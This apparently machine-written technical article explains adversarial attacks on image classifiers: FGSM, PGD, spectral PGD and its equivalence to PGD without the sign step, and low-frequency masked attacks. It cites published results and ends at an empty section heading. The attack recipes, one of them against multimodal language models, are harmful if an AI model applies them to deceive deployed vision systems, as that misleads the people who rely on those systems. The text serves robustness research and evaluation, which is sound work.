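# Spectral PGD and Low-Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Vision Models

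## Adversarial attacks and the spatial frequencies of an image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a vision model give a wrong answer. The altered image, called an adversarial example, usually looks much like the original to a person. Researchers build these attacks largely to test models, because a model that fails under a change nobody would notice has probably not learned what its accuracy on ordinary images suggests. A perturbation is itself a kind of image, with smooth and fine-grained parts, and researchers disagree about which parts cause the model's errors.

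### Gradients and the budget

A digital image is a list of numbers between 0 and 255, one for each colour at each pixel. A classifier turns that list into a score for each label it can assign. The loss is a number that grows as the score for the correct label falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. To choose the adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one pass.

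Without a limit the attacker could simply paste in a different picture, so attack papers set a budget, ε. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ bound, which caps the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here δ is the perturbation. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight grey levels out of 255, so a pixel at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The bound does not limit how many pixels change, and most attacks change nearly all of them. 8/255 is still a standard setting, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it as the default for its tests. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) used 16/255, the limit in a 2017 attack-and-defence competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

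In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why changing each pixel value by as little as eight grey levels can be enough to fool a classifier. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. For a fixed ε, the effect grows with the number of pixel values, and a colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 of them. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work. They changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a perturbation about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit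 image can record.

### One step, then many

That argument leads directly to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is zero), so every pixel with a nonzero slope, however small, moves by the full budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack to make one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with a large budget of a quarter of the full pixel range.

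FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original image, and these can mislead once the image has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

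where α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Under an ℓ∞ budget the projection is only clipping. Take a pixel that began at 120, with a budget of eight levels and a step of two. If it has reached 127, the next upward step carries it to 129 and the projection sets it back to 128. A pixel that began at 252 stops at 255, since no brighter value exists. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

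Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. If they were right, an attack that rearranges the same gradient information may reach a high loss sooner, but its final loss should not be much higher.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) added momentum, a common refinement, to the sign attack. Each step follows a decaying sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction, helps the attack get past poor local maxima and makes the result more likely to fool other models.

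### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

FGSM and PGD as written are white-box attacks because they need the target model's own gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and then applies it to the target. This often works, though less reliably. When Dong and colleagues attacked the classifier Inception v3 with repeated sign steps, they succeeded on every image, but only 22.8% of the same perturbations also fooled the related Inception v4. A single FGSM step transferred slightly better, at 28.2%, so strengthening an attack on one model can make it transfer less well. Adding momentum to the repeated steps raised the transfer rate to 48.8%.

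In a query attack, the attacker sees only the target model's outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from many slightly altered copies of the image. If they are only labels, the attacker has to search by trial and error. Both methods take many queries. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that a white-box attack on an ImageNet classifier may need as few as 10 gradients, while a query attack needs on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 queries. The literature uses "black-box" for both transfer and query attacks, which can be confusing because a method that saves queries may not transfer well.

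Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one, which flips the sign in the formula. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Sharma and colleagues doubled the budget to 32/255 for them.

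The two recurring measures are attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its aim, and adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. They need not add up to 100%, because a model misclassifies some images even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The attack thus made the model misclassify about 21% of the images it had classified correctly, while its total error under attack is over 26%.

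Adversarial accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. RobustBench's second entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but 73.10% under a gradient attack adapted to that defence. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so adversarial accuracy is best read as an upper limit on robustness.

The leaders on that list owe their scores mainly to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as two nested problems:

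$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed perturbation of each image. The outer problem is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In 2017 their best CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack. The method is slow because every training step includes a multi-step attack, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), models adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks at this budget classify 82% to 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary reference model. The protection is also uneven, because a model learns to resist the perturbations that the training attack produces and may stay weak against allowed ones that it seldom produces. Spatial frequency is one way to describe which perturbations those are.

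### Spatial frequency and the cosine transform

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. A plain, evenly lit wall has no variation, so its frequency is zero. A soft shadow across the wall has low frequency because it darkens gradually over hundreds of pixels. A brick texture has high frequency when seen from far enough away that brick and mortar alternate every pixel or two. Most photographs contain all of these frequencies.

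The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures how much of each an image has. It rewrites a row of N pixels as a sum of N cosine waves, running from flat to rapidly alternating. Romberg and Davenport (2019), in *Cosine transforms*, give the waves as

$$\psi_0[n] = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \qquad \psi_k[n] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\,\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\pi k}{N}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)\Big) \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,N-1$$

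where n is the pixel's position, counted from 0. With N = 4 the four waves are:

| Wave | Pixel 0 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | flat |
| k = 1 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 | one slope |
| k = 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | down and up again |
| k = 3 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 | alternating |

To find how much of a wave a row contains, multiply the row by the wave, pixel by pixel, and add up the products. The result is that wave's coefficient. Rows standing for the wall, the shadow and the bricks, all with an average brightness of 100, come out like this:

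| Row | Pixel values | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow | 130, 110, 90, 70 | 200 | 44.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Bricks | 130, 70, 130, 70 | 200 | 23.0 | 0 | 55.4 |

The bricks still contain a fair amount of the slow wave, because a pattern that starts bright and ends dark has some overall slope in brightness, even if it alternates in between. Most real images also contain frequencies from more than one band.

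These waves are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the products of matching entries in any two different waves sum to zero. So the transform is invertible, since multiplying each wave by its coefficient and adding the results gives back the original row exactly. The transform also preserves Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. For the shadow row, the squares of the four pixels add up to 42,000, and so do the squares of the four coefficients, apart from rounding in the table. Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, describes eight versions of the transform and calls this one the most popular, because its lowest wave is flat.

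The ℓ∞ budget ε limits the largest change to any pixel, not the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Changing one pixel by eight levels gives the same Euclidean length as changing four pixels by four levels each, but the largest change is eight levels in the first case and four in the second. The DCT preserves Euclidean length but can alter the largest entry, so an attack that works with DCT coefficients still has to convert back to pixels to check that it has stayed within ε.

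For a whole image, each pattern is the product of a vertical wave and a horizontal one, and software transforms each colour channel separately. The coefficients form a square table with the smoothest patterns in the top left corner. Photographs concentrate most of their content there, and JPEG compression exploits this. Romberg and Davenport show a photograph that still closely resembles the original after being rebuilt from only 10 of the 64 coefficients in each block of 8 × 8 pixels. A perturbation has its own table of coefficients, and the term "low-frequency attack" refers to the frequencies in that table, regardless of the image being attacked.

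### New coordinates or fewer frequencies

An attack can use frequency in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the attacker adjusts DCT coefficients instead of pixels. Because the DCT is invertible, the same perturbations remain available, though the attack may take different steps to reach them. *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective* (Wang, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020) builds spectral PGD on this idea, and the attack can change any frequency.

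Alternatively, an attacker can forbid some frequencies with a mask that sets their coefficients to zero. On the four-pixel row, suppose the attacker keeps only the two smoothest waves. The alternating perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8 is no longer possible. The mask reduces it to roughly +4.0, +1.7, −1.7, −4.0, which has about 15% of the original squared length. An attacker who uses a low-frequency constrained attack accepts that loss, hoping that the remaining smooth perturbations are unusually effective. Evidence about one kind of attack does not carry over to the other, because a mask rules out perturbations that a change of coordinates leaves available.

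Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on which frequencies matter, and there are three views on that. The views overlap somewhat. Guo and colleagues, for example, favour low frequencies but report that unrestricted searches produce almost entirely high-frequency perturbations.

- **Low frequencies matter most:** networks respond especially to the smooth patterns that carry an image's content, so attacks confined to those patterns find errors more easily.
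- **High frequencies matter most:** adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine detail, so a defender can blunt them by filtering fine detail out.
- **No band is special:** as Wang and colleagues conjecture, adversarial perturbations can occur at any frequency, so a defence that removes one band leaves weaknesses in the others.

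## How spectral PGD works and why it equals PGD without the sign

Spectral PGD (SPGD), which Wang and colleagues developed at Intel Labs, takes PGD's gradient steps on DCT coefficients instead of pixels. It also drops the sign function, which matters much more than the change of coordinates. They proved in the paper introducing the attack that SPGD is identical to PGD without the sign function, so the DCT is not needed to run it.

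### The algorithm, line by line

The attack needs an image with pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget ε, a number of steps R, a step size α and a momentum factor μ. It runs as follows:

1. Add a random change between −ε and ε to every pixel.
2. Apply the DCT, which gives a table of coefficients z.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients. Backpropagation handles this easily, because the inverse DCT acts like one extra layer in front of the model.
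4. Blend that gradient into a running average, m ← μm + (1 − μ)∇J. The average starts out as the gradient at the random starting point.
5. Add αm to the coefficients.
6. Apply the inverse DCT to get back to pixels.
7. Clip each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range 0 to 255.
8. Apply the DCT again and return to line 3, until R steps are complete.

Wang and colleagues set the momentum coefficient μ to 0.75, so each gradient after the first contributes a quarter of the running average when it is added. Momentum has no effect in the first step because the average is just the first gradient. By the third step, that gradient still makes up 56% of the average. Over a full attack, momentum lowered the target model's accuracy from 48.49% to 45.68%.

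The step size is 75 million. Wang and colleagues searched from 10,000 to a billion and kept the value that made the attack most effective against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group. The number is so large mostly because pixel values are measured in grey levels from 0 to 255. A sign step has a fixed length, whereas a raw step is α times the slope of the loss, and the slopes are tiny because changing one pixel by one grey level hardly affects the loss. With α at 75 million, a slope of about one ten-millionth per grey level moves a pixel by about eight levels. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the equivalent step size would be about 1,150. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, used raw gradients on that smaller scale and searched step sizes from 1 to 30,000 and beyond.

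Raw slopes also depend on the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, whose slope shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct label approaches one. A fixed α therefore moves a confidently classified image less than a doubtful one, whereas a sign step moves both equally. As a result, a model could look robust to SPGD just because it is confident.

### Why the transform cancels out

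Let A be the matrix of the inverse DCT, so that x = Az. Its columns are the cosine waves ψₖ, which are orthonormal, so AAᵀ is the identity matrix.

Write f for the loss. Raising coefficient k slightly adds a little of wave k to the image, so the loss changes according to the pixel slopes along that wave:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \psi_k \cdot \nabla_x f, \qquad \text{or, for all coefficients together,} \qquad \nabla_z f = A^{\top}\nabla_x f$$

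Multiplying both sides by A gives

$$A\,\nabla_z f = AA^{\top}\nabla_x f = \nabla_x f$$

Now take a step on the coefficients and convert the result back to pixels:

$$A(z + \alpha \nabla_z f) = Az + \alpha A \nabla_z f = x + \alpha \nabla_x f$$

The right-hand side is a PGD step that uses the gradient instead of its sign. This also holds with momentum, because A is linear and so turns an average of coefficient gradients into the same average of pixel gradients. Both versions clip in pixel space. So if the two attacks start from the same random point, they produce the same image after every step, apart from rounding errors. Wang and colleagues also confirmed the equivalence by experiment.

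The proof relies only on the DCT being orthogonal (AAᵀ = I), so any other orthogonal transform would produce exactly the same adversarial images, even a random rotation of the pixel coordinates that has nothing to do with spatial frequency. Wang and colleagues chose the DCT over the discrete Fourier transform because it causes less distortion near the edges of an image, but by their own proof this choice cannot have affected the attack.

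The sign must be dropped for the two attacks to match, and the reason is geometric. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis et al., 2026) describes the usual rule for PGD steps, in which the attacker divides the gradient by its length under a Euclidean budget and takes its sign under an ℓ∞ budget. An orthogonal transform preserves Euclidean length but not the largest entry, so the gradient points the same way in every orthogonal coordinate system, while the vector of signs depends on the axes.

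### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss has gradient (3, 0.1), the budget is 1, and the attack starts from the unaltered image. The two DCT waves are (0.71, 0.71), which is flat, and (0.71, −0.71), which slopes.

The gradient's DCT coefficients are 3.1/√2 = 2.19 and 2.9/√2 = 2.05. With a step size of 0.5, the attack adds 1.10 to the flat coefficient and 1.03 to the sloping one. Converted back to pixels, those changes add up to 1.5 on the first pixel and almost cancel on the second, leaving 0.05. Multiplying the pixel gradient by 0.5 gives the same change, (1.5, 0.05). Clipping then reduces it to (1, 0.05).

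A pixel sign step of size 1, the full budget, gives (1, 1). Taking the sign of the DCT coefficients instead is a third attack. Both coefficients become +1, the inverse DCT turns them into (1.41, 0), and clipping reduces that to (1, 0), so the second pixel does not move even though its slope is positive.

| Type of step | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, step 0.5, in pixels or DCT coefficients | (1.5, 0.05) | (1, 0.05) |
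| Sign of the pixel gradient, step 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sign of the DCT coefficients, step 1 | (1.41, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Raw gradient, step 0.5, in a DCT without its scaling factors | (1.11, −0.34) | (1, −0.34) |

If the loss were linear, the pixel sign step would be the best of these, raising the loss by 3.1, compared with 3.005 for the raw step. But real losses curve, so a slope of 0.1 on the second pixel can easily turn negative once the first pixel has moved. The sign step still moves the second pixel by the full amount allowed, while the raw step barely moves pixels with slopes that small.

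The difference also depends on the step size. With a step size of 10 instead of 0.5, the raw step would be (30, 1), which clips to (1, 1), the same as the sign step. As α grows, a clipped raw step turns into FGSM, because every pixel with a nonzero slope reaches the edge of the budget. SPGD's step size of 75 million falls in between, so pixels with steep slopes reach the edge and pixels with shallow slopes barely move.

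### Changes that break the equivalence

The proof needs every frequency to receive the same treatment. If an attack multiplies the coefficients of the gradient by weights, collected in a diagonal matrix W, the step in pixels becomes

$$x + \alpha\, A W A^{\top} \nabla_x f$$

Weighting every DCT coefficient of the gradient equally only changes the step size, but with unequal weights the transform no longer cancels. A frequency mask is the extreme case, where every weight is zero or one. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) instead lowers the weights gradually as frequency rises, in an attack on language models that accept images. The attack multiplies each coefficient by (1 − d)ᵖ, where d rises from 0 for the flat pattern to 1 for the finest, then converts the result back to pixels and takes the sign.

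Unequal weights can also arise by accident, because some versions of the DCT leave out the factors √(1/N) and √(2/N) that give every wave a length of 1. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) includes them. Without them, raw-gradient steps on the coefficients would move the flat wave half as far, relative to its slope, as the others. The last row of the table above shows a two-pixel example in which the second pixel moves down even though moving it up would raise the loss. The overall step still raises the loss, but reimplementing SPGD with such a transform produces a different attack.

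Taking the sign of the DCT coefficients also breaks the equivalence, and the result is shown in the third row of the table. If the attacker instead transforms the pixel gradient with the DCT and back again before taking the sign, the two transforms cancel and the result is ordinary PGD.

The budget is the only other part of the attack that depends on the choice of coordinates. SPGD converts back to pixels before clipping, so it always respects the usual ℓ∞ bound. *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2020) describes PGD with an ℓ∞ budget on the DCT coefficients instead. The altered CIFAR-10 images looked unchanged to people, but were much further from the originals in pixel ℓ∞ distance and could fool classifiers trained only against small pixel changes. In the two-pixel case, a limit of 1 on each coefficient allows a pixel change of 1.41. For N pixels, the factor can be at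 most √N, which is 32 for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. Success rates under a coefficient budget and a pixel budget with the same ε are therefore not comparable.

Kouni and colleagues change both the transform and the budget. They use a Gabor frame, a set of short, localised, overlapping waves that outnumber the pixels, and they limit a weighted length of the perturbation δ by requiring δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M depends on the waves and their weights. The steepest direction under that budget is M⁻¹ times the gradient. This differs from the raw gradient direction unless M weights all directions equally, as it does for an orthogonal transform with equal weights.

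### Results on a PGD-trained model

Wang and colleagues compared SPGD with PGD on a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained with PGD. The budget was eight grey levels. They ran PGD with a step size of two levels, as in training, and with a step size of eight, which can use up the budget in a single step. The table gives adversarial accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack steps | SPGD | PGD, step 8 | PGD, step 2 |
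|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.77% | 62.71% | 79.95% |
| 2 | 50.16% | 51.78% | 72.37% |
| 3 | 48.18% | 48.43% | 65.33% |
| 5 | 46.49% | 46.63% | 55.53% |
| 10 | 45.96% | 46.11% | 47.31% |
| 20 | 45.67% | 45.94% | 45.88% |

SPGD appears much faster than PGD when PGD uses a small step size. When PGD uses a large step size, SPGD leads by about six points after one step, under two points after two, and almost nothing from the third step on.

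After 20 steps, all three attacks leave the model with roughly 46% accuracy. The largest gap is 0.27 points, or 27 of the 10,000 test images. The losses are also close, at 3.243 for PGD with small steps, 3.231 for SPGD and 3.133 for PGD with large steps. This fits the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks reach similar losses.

### Does the early gain come from frequency?

Strictly speaking, the gain cannot come from the DCT, because a random rotation in its place would have produced the same numbers. The gain must come from differences between SPGD and the two PGD runs in pixel space. One difference is how far a pixel can move.

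Each attack starts from a random point, with every pixel between eight levels below and eight levels above its original value. When a pixel's slope is positive, one sign step of eight levels takes it to the upper edge of the budget only if it started at or above its original value. On average it ends up six levels above the original. With a step of two levels the average is just under two, so most of the perturbation after one step is still random noise. An SPGD step can take a pixel to the edge of the budget wherever it started, provided the slope is steep enough (here, at least about two ten-millionths per grey level).

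FGSM is a useful check because it has no random start and moves every pixel by the full eight levels. Mądry and colleagues found that it left their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model with 56.1% accuracy, slightly below the 56.77% that SPGD left after one step. Wang and colleagues appear to have attacked the same model, since 20 steps of PGD left 45.8% accuracy in one paper and 45.88% in the other. So even a simple gradient attack that keeps the sign function matches SPGD's first step. PGD would have done the same with a first step of 16 levels, which is enough to move any pixel from one edge of the budget to the other.

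Using the raw gradient may still strengthen the attack by itself. Yang and colleagues compared signed and raw PGD on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, without any frequency transform and with a separately tuned step size for each. After one step, the raw attack left 58.74% accuracy and the signed attack left 65.51%. Part of that gap again comes from the starting point, because the raw attack began at the original image and the signed one at a random point. But the raw step also changed pixels less, by about 3.0 grey levels on average compared with 4.3. The two attacks were level after three steps, and after seven the signed attack was stronger, leaving 43.19% accuracy compared with 44.54%.

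Yang and colleagues attribute the signed attack's lead in later steps to its larger moves. After seven steps, it had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of the budget, compared with 59.1% for the raw attack. They also blame clipping, which discards any part of the accumulated change that exceeds the budget. If the budget is eight levels and a pixel's raw steps add up to 20, clipping stores 8, and a later step of −5 brings the pixel down to 3. Their own attack, Raw Gradient Descent (RGD), keeps the unclipped total and clips only the copy given to the model. The same step then lowers the total from 20 to 15, and the pixel stays at the edge. RGD left 42.88% accuracy after seven steps, making it a slightly stronger attack than signed PGD.

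SPGD clips its running image at every step, so it should have the same weakness as raw PGD. Momentum probably makes up for some of it, since the running average also preserves information about earlier gradients. That would explain why momentum improved SPGD by nearly three points, while Wang and colleagues got their best PGD results without it. Without momentum, SPGD's 48.49% would have been clearly worse than the final result of either PGD run.

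Because of this equivalence, we can also use results about raw PGD to predict how SPGD will perform, and some of them are discouraging. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 8/255 and transferred them to an ordinary DenseNet-121. Signed PGD succeeded on 54.52% of images, raw PGD on 24.34% and RGD on 59.42%. On adversarially trained targets, raw PGD did about as well as signed PGD or slightly better. A strong first step in a white-box test is no reason to expect SPGD to transfer well, though momentum might change its transfer results.

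### Adversarial training with fewer steps

Wang and colleagues focused mainly on the early steps because a shorter attack reduces the compute needed for adversarial training. They trained CIFAR-10 models with five or ten steps of either attack at ε = 8, with a PGD step size of two levels. They tested each model with 20 steps of each attack.

| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD, ε = 8 | SPGD, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 16 | SPGD, ε = 16 |
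|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD, 10 steps | 87.63% | 49.54% | 49.60% | 18.38% | 15.08% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.25% | 47.26% | 45.80% | 28.92% | 15.15% |
| SPGD, 5 steps | 87.76% | 48.85% | 49.12% | 17.32% | 14.08% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 88.47% | 44.95% | 44.74% | 18.39% | 15.10% |

When attacked at the budget used in training, the SPGD-trained models did better than the PGD-trained models under both PGD and SPGD. The model trained with five SPGD steps also beat the one trained with ten PGD steps, using about half the computation for attacks. Reducing the steps from ten to five lowered the adversarial accuracy of SPGD training by less than a point, while PGD training lost 2.3 points under PGD and 1.1 under SPGD.

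However, the PGD-trained models were at a disadvantage, because five steps of two levels can move a pixel by at most ten levels, and crossing the whole budget takes 16. In the earlier attacks on the reference model, five PGD steps of two levels left 55.53% accuracy, while five steps of eight levels left 46.63%, practically the same as SPGD. Wang and colleagues trained no model with the larger PGD steps, so their experiment shows that SPGD is better than a poorly tuned short PGD attack, but not whether it would beat a well-tuned one.

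Yang and colleagues later found a similar pattern without the DCT. They trained three kinds of network with signed PGD or RGD and tested them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. With five training steps, switching to RGD raised a ResNet's adversarial accuracy from 29.32% to 44.67%. With ten steps the gain was smaller, from 38.15% to 47.16%. The other two networks also gained more at five steps than at ten. Some of these gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from 84.41% to 76.35% for the five-step ResNet. RGD and SPGD are different attacks, but both use the raw gradient. The RGD results suggest that training with few steps can benefit from raw gradients even when the attack doesn't use frequency.

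In the columns for ε = 16, twice the training budget, results from only one attack can be misleading. Under PGD, the model trained with ten PGD steps seems far more robust than its SPGD-trained counterpart, with 28.92% accuracy against 18.38%. Under SPGD, the two models score almost the same, at 15.15% and 15.08%. Both attacks have the same budget, so the lower accuracy is the better estimate of robustness, and nearly half of the PGD-trained model's accuracy under PGD was due to the weakness of that attack.

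Part of the weakness again comes from distance. Twenty steps of two levels can move a pixel by at most 40 levels. At ε = 16, crossing from one edge of the budget to the other takes 32 levels, so at least 16 of the 20 steps have to go in the same direction. At ε = 32, the crossing takes 64 levels, which is more than the attack can cover. At that budget, the model trained with ten PGD steps kept 18.37% accuracy under PGD and only 1.30% under SPGD. Distance cannot explain all of this, because the same PGD attack reduced the SPGD-trained model's accuracy to 4.36%. The PGD-trained model may have learned to resist small sign steps specifically, since its training included no other kind. Testing it at ε = 16 with larger sign steps would help to settle this.

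### Other meanings of "spectral"

Wang and colleagues found both low and high frequencies in SPGD's perturbations and conjectured from this that every band is vulnerable. Because SPGD is equivalent to PGD without the sign function, that version of PGD produces the same frequencies. "Spectral" therefore refers to the coordinates in which they wrote the attack, not to a preference for any frequency.

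Later papers tend to use other names for this kind of update. Yang and colleagues, who do not cite SPGD, call the clipped version "PGD (raw)". *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, covers RGD alongside the Fast Gradient Non-sign Method and other attempts to keep the magnitude information that the sign function discards. Readers will find more evidence on SPGD under "raw gradient" or "non-sign" than under "spectral".

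Spectral PGD is also easy to confuse with the spectral projected gradient method, an older method from numerical optimisation that chooses its step length from the change in the gradient between successive points. "Spectral" there refers to the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how sharply the function curves in different directions. The method has no connection with images or cosine waves. Another attack has almost the same abbreviation, but its S stands for "sparse", and it limits how many pixels may change.

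A third meaning appears in the literature on PGD, where *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (2024) examines the singular spectrum of perturbations. Any table of pixel changes is a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the singular values measure the strength of each pattern. The paper reports that PGD often affects only some of an image's singular values, so its perturbations are approximately low-rank, meaning that a few patterns make up most of each perturbation. A low-rank perturbation can still have a high frequency. For example, a checkerboard of +8 and −8 alternates at every pixel, but it has the lowest rank possible for a nonzero perturbation because it is a single column-times-row pattern.

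## How an attack is confined to low frequencies

Spectral PGD can perturb every frequency, whereas an attack constrained to low frequencies masks out the higher ones. Masking takes only a few lines of code, but keeping the perturbation both smooth and within the pixel budget is harder, because the usual way of enforcing the budget reintroduces high frequencies.

### The mask and its gradient

Sharma and colleagues define the operation as

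$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(m \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

where IDCT is the inverse DCT, m is the frequency mask and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The model receives x + FreqMask(δ), so the mask smooths the perturbation but leaves the photograph sharp.

Let A again be the matrix of the inverse DCT, and put the mask's zeros and ones on the diagonal of a matrix M. Then FreqMask(δ) = Pδ, with P = AMAᵀ. This matrix is symmetric, and P² = P because masking a second time removes nothing more. By the chain rule,

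$$\nabla_\delta J(x + P\delta, y) = P^{\top} g = P g$$

where g is the ordinary pixel gradient at x + Pδ. Backpropagating through the mask therefore gives the usual gradient with its high frequencies removed.

Take a row of four pixels with gradient (3, −1, 2, 0), and keep only the two smoothest waves:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1.15 | 1 | 2.77 | 3, −1, 2, 0 |
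| Masked gradient | 2 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.75, 1.31, 0.69, 0.25 |

The masked gradient has 38% of the original gradient's squared length. The second pixel's entry has changed sign, from −1 to 1.31. No combination of the two smooth waves can darken that pixel while brightening both of its neighbours. The neighbours affect the loss more, so a masked attack brightens all three pixels.

Some frequency attacks filter the photograph as well as the perturbation. In the general recipe that Kouni and colleagues give for earlier work, the mask acts on the whole attacked image, so the gradient is computed at P(x + δ) instead of x + Pδ. With a mask of zeros and ones, the gradient contains the same frequencies either way. But a gradient computed on a blurred photograph may be wrong for the sharp image that the attacker submits.

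### Three places to apply the mask

Sharma and colleagues mask the perturbation δ each time they compute the loss. The stored δ may contain any frequency, but the model receives only the masked version. They mask δ once more when the attack ends.

In DCT-PGD, Maiya and colleagues mask each gradient before taking the step. They do not filter the resulting perturbation before it reaches the model, so any fine detail that enters later in the step stays in the image.

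An attacker can also search only over the low-frequency coefficients. Guo and colleagues store a small square table of them, fill the rest of the full table with zeros and apply the inverse DCT. They show that the gradient with respect to the small table is the DCT of the pixel gradient with the high-frequency coefficients dropped.

With raw-gradient steps, the three methods are the same attack if each starts from the unaltered image and nothing needs clipping. Masking inside the loss changes the model's input by P(αPg), which equals αPg because P² = P. Masking the gradient changes the input by αPg directly. In the coefficient search, the inverse DCT turns the step on the small table into αPg.

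The sign function breaks this equivalence. Suppose the masked gradient is a smooth slope, (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Its sign is a sharp edge, (1, 1, −1, −1), with about 15% of its squared length in the finest wave. DCT-PGD feeds this edge to the model unchanged. An attack that masks inside the loss smooths the edge first, so the model receives (1.21, 0.5, −0.5, −1.21). This perturbation has no high frequencies, but two of its pixels exceed a budget of 1.

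The order of the mask and the sign also matters. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attack models that answer questions about images. They take the sign of the full gradient, add it to the perturbation and only then remove the unwanted frequencies. A step taken this way can lower the loss instead of raising it. Suppose the mask keeps only the flat wave and the gradient is (3, −1, −1, 0). The gradient's entries add up to +1, so brightening the whole row raises the loss. But their signs add up to −1, so the masked step darkens the row and the loss falls. Masking before taking the sign would have brightened the row.

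A random start needs masking too, because independent noise in each pixel contains every frequency.

Searching over coefficients suits query attacks particularly well because they have no gradient to mask. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), which estimates its direction from the target's scores, draws random values for the low-frequency coefficients, sets the others to zero and applies the inverse DCT. For a colour image 224 pixels square, this reduces the number of values to be chosen from 150,528 to 9,408. *QEBA* (2020) samples from a similar block of coefficients. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) adds an orthogonal matrix that mixes the kept coefficients, which changes the directions the search tries but cannot restore frequencies that the mask has removed.

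### Blurring and resizing

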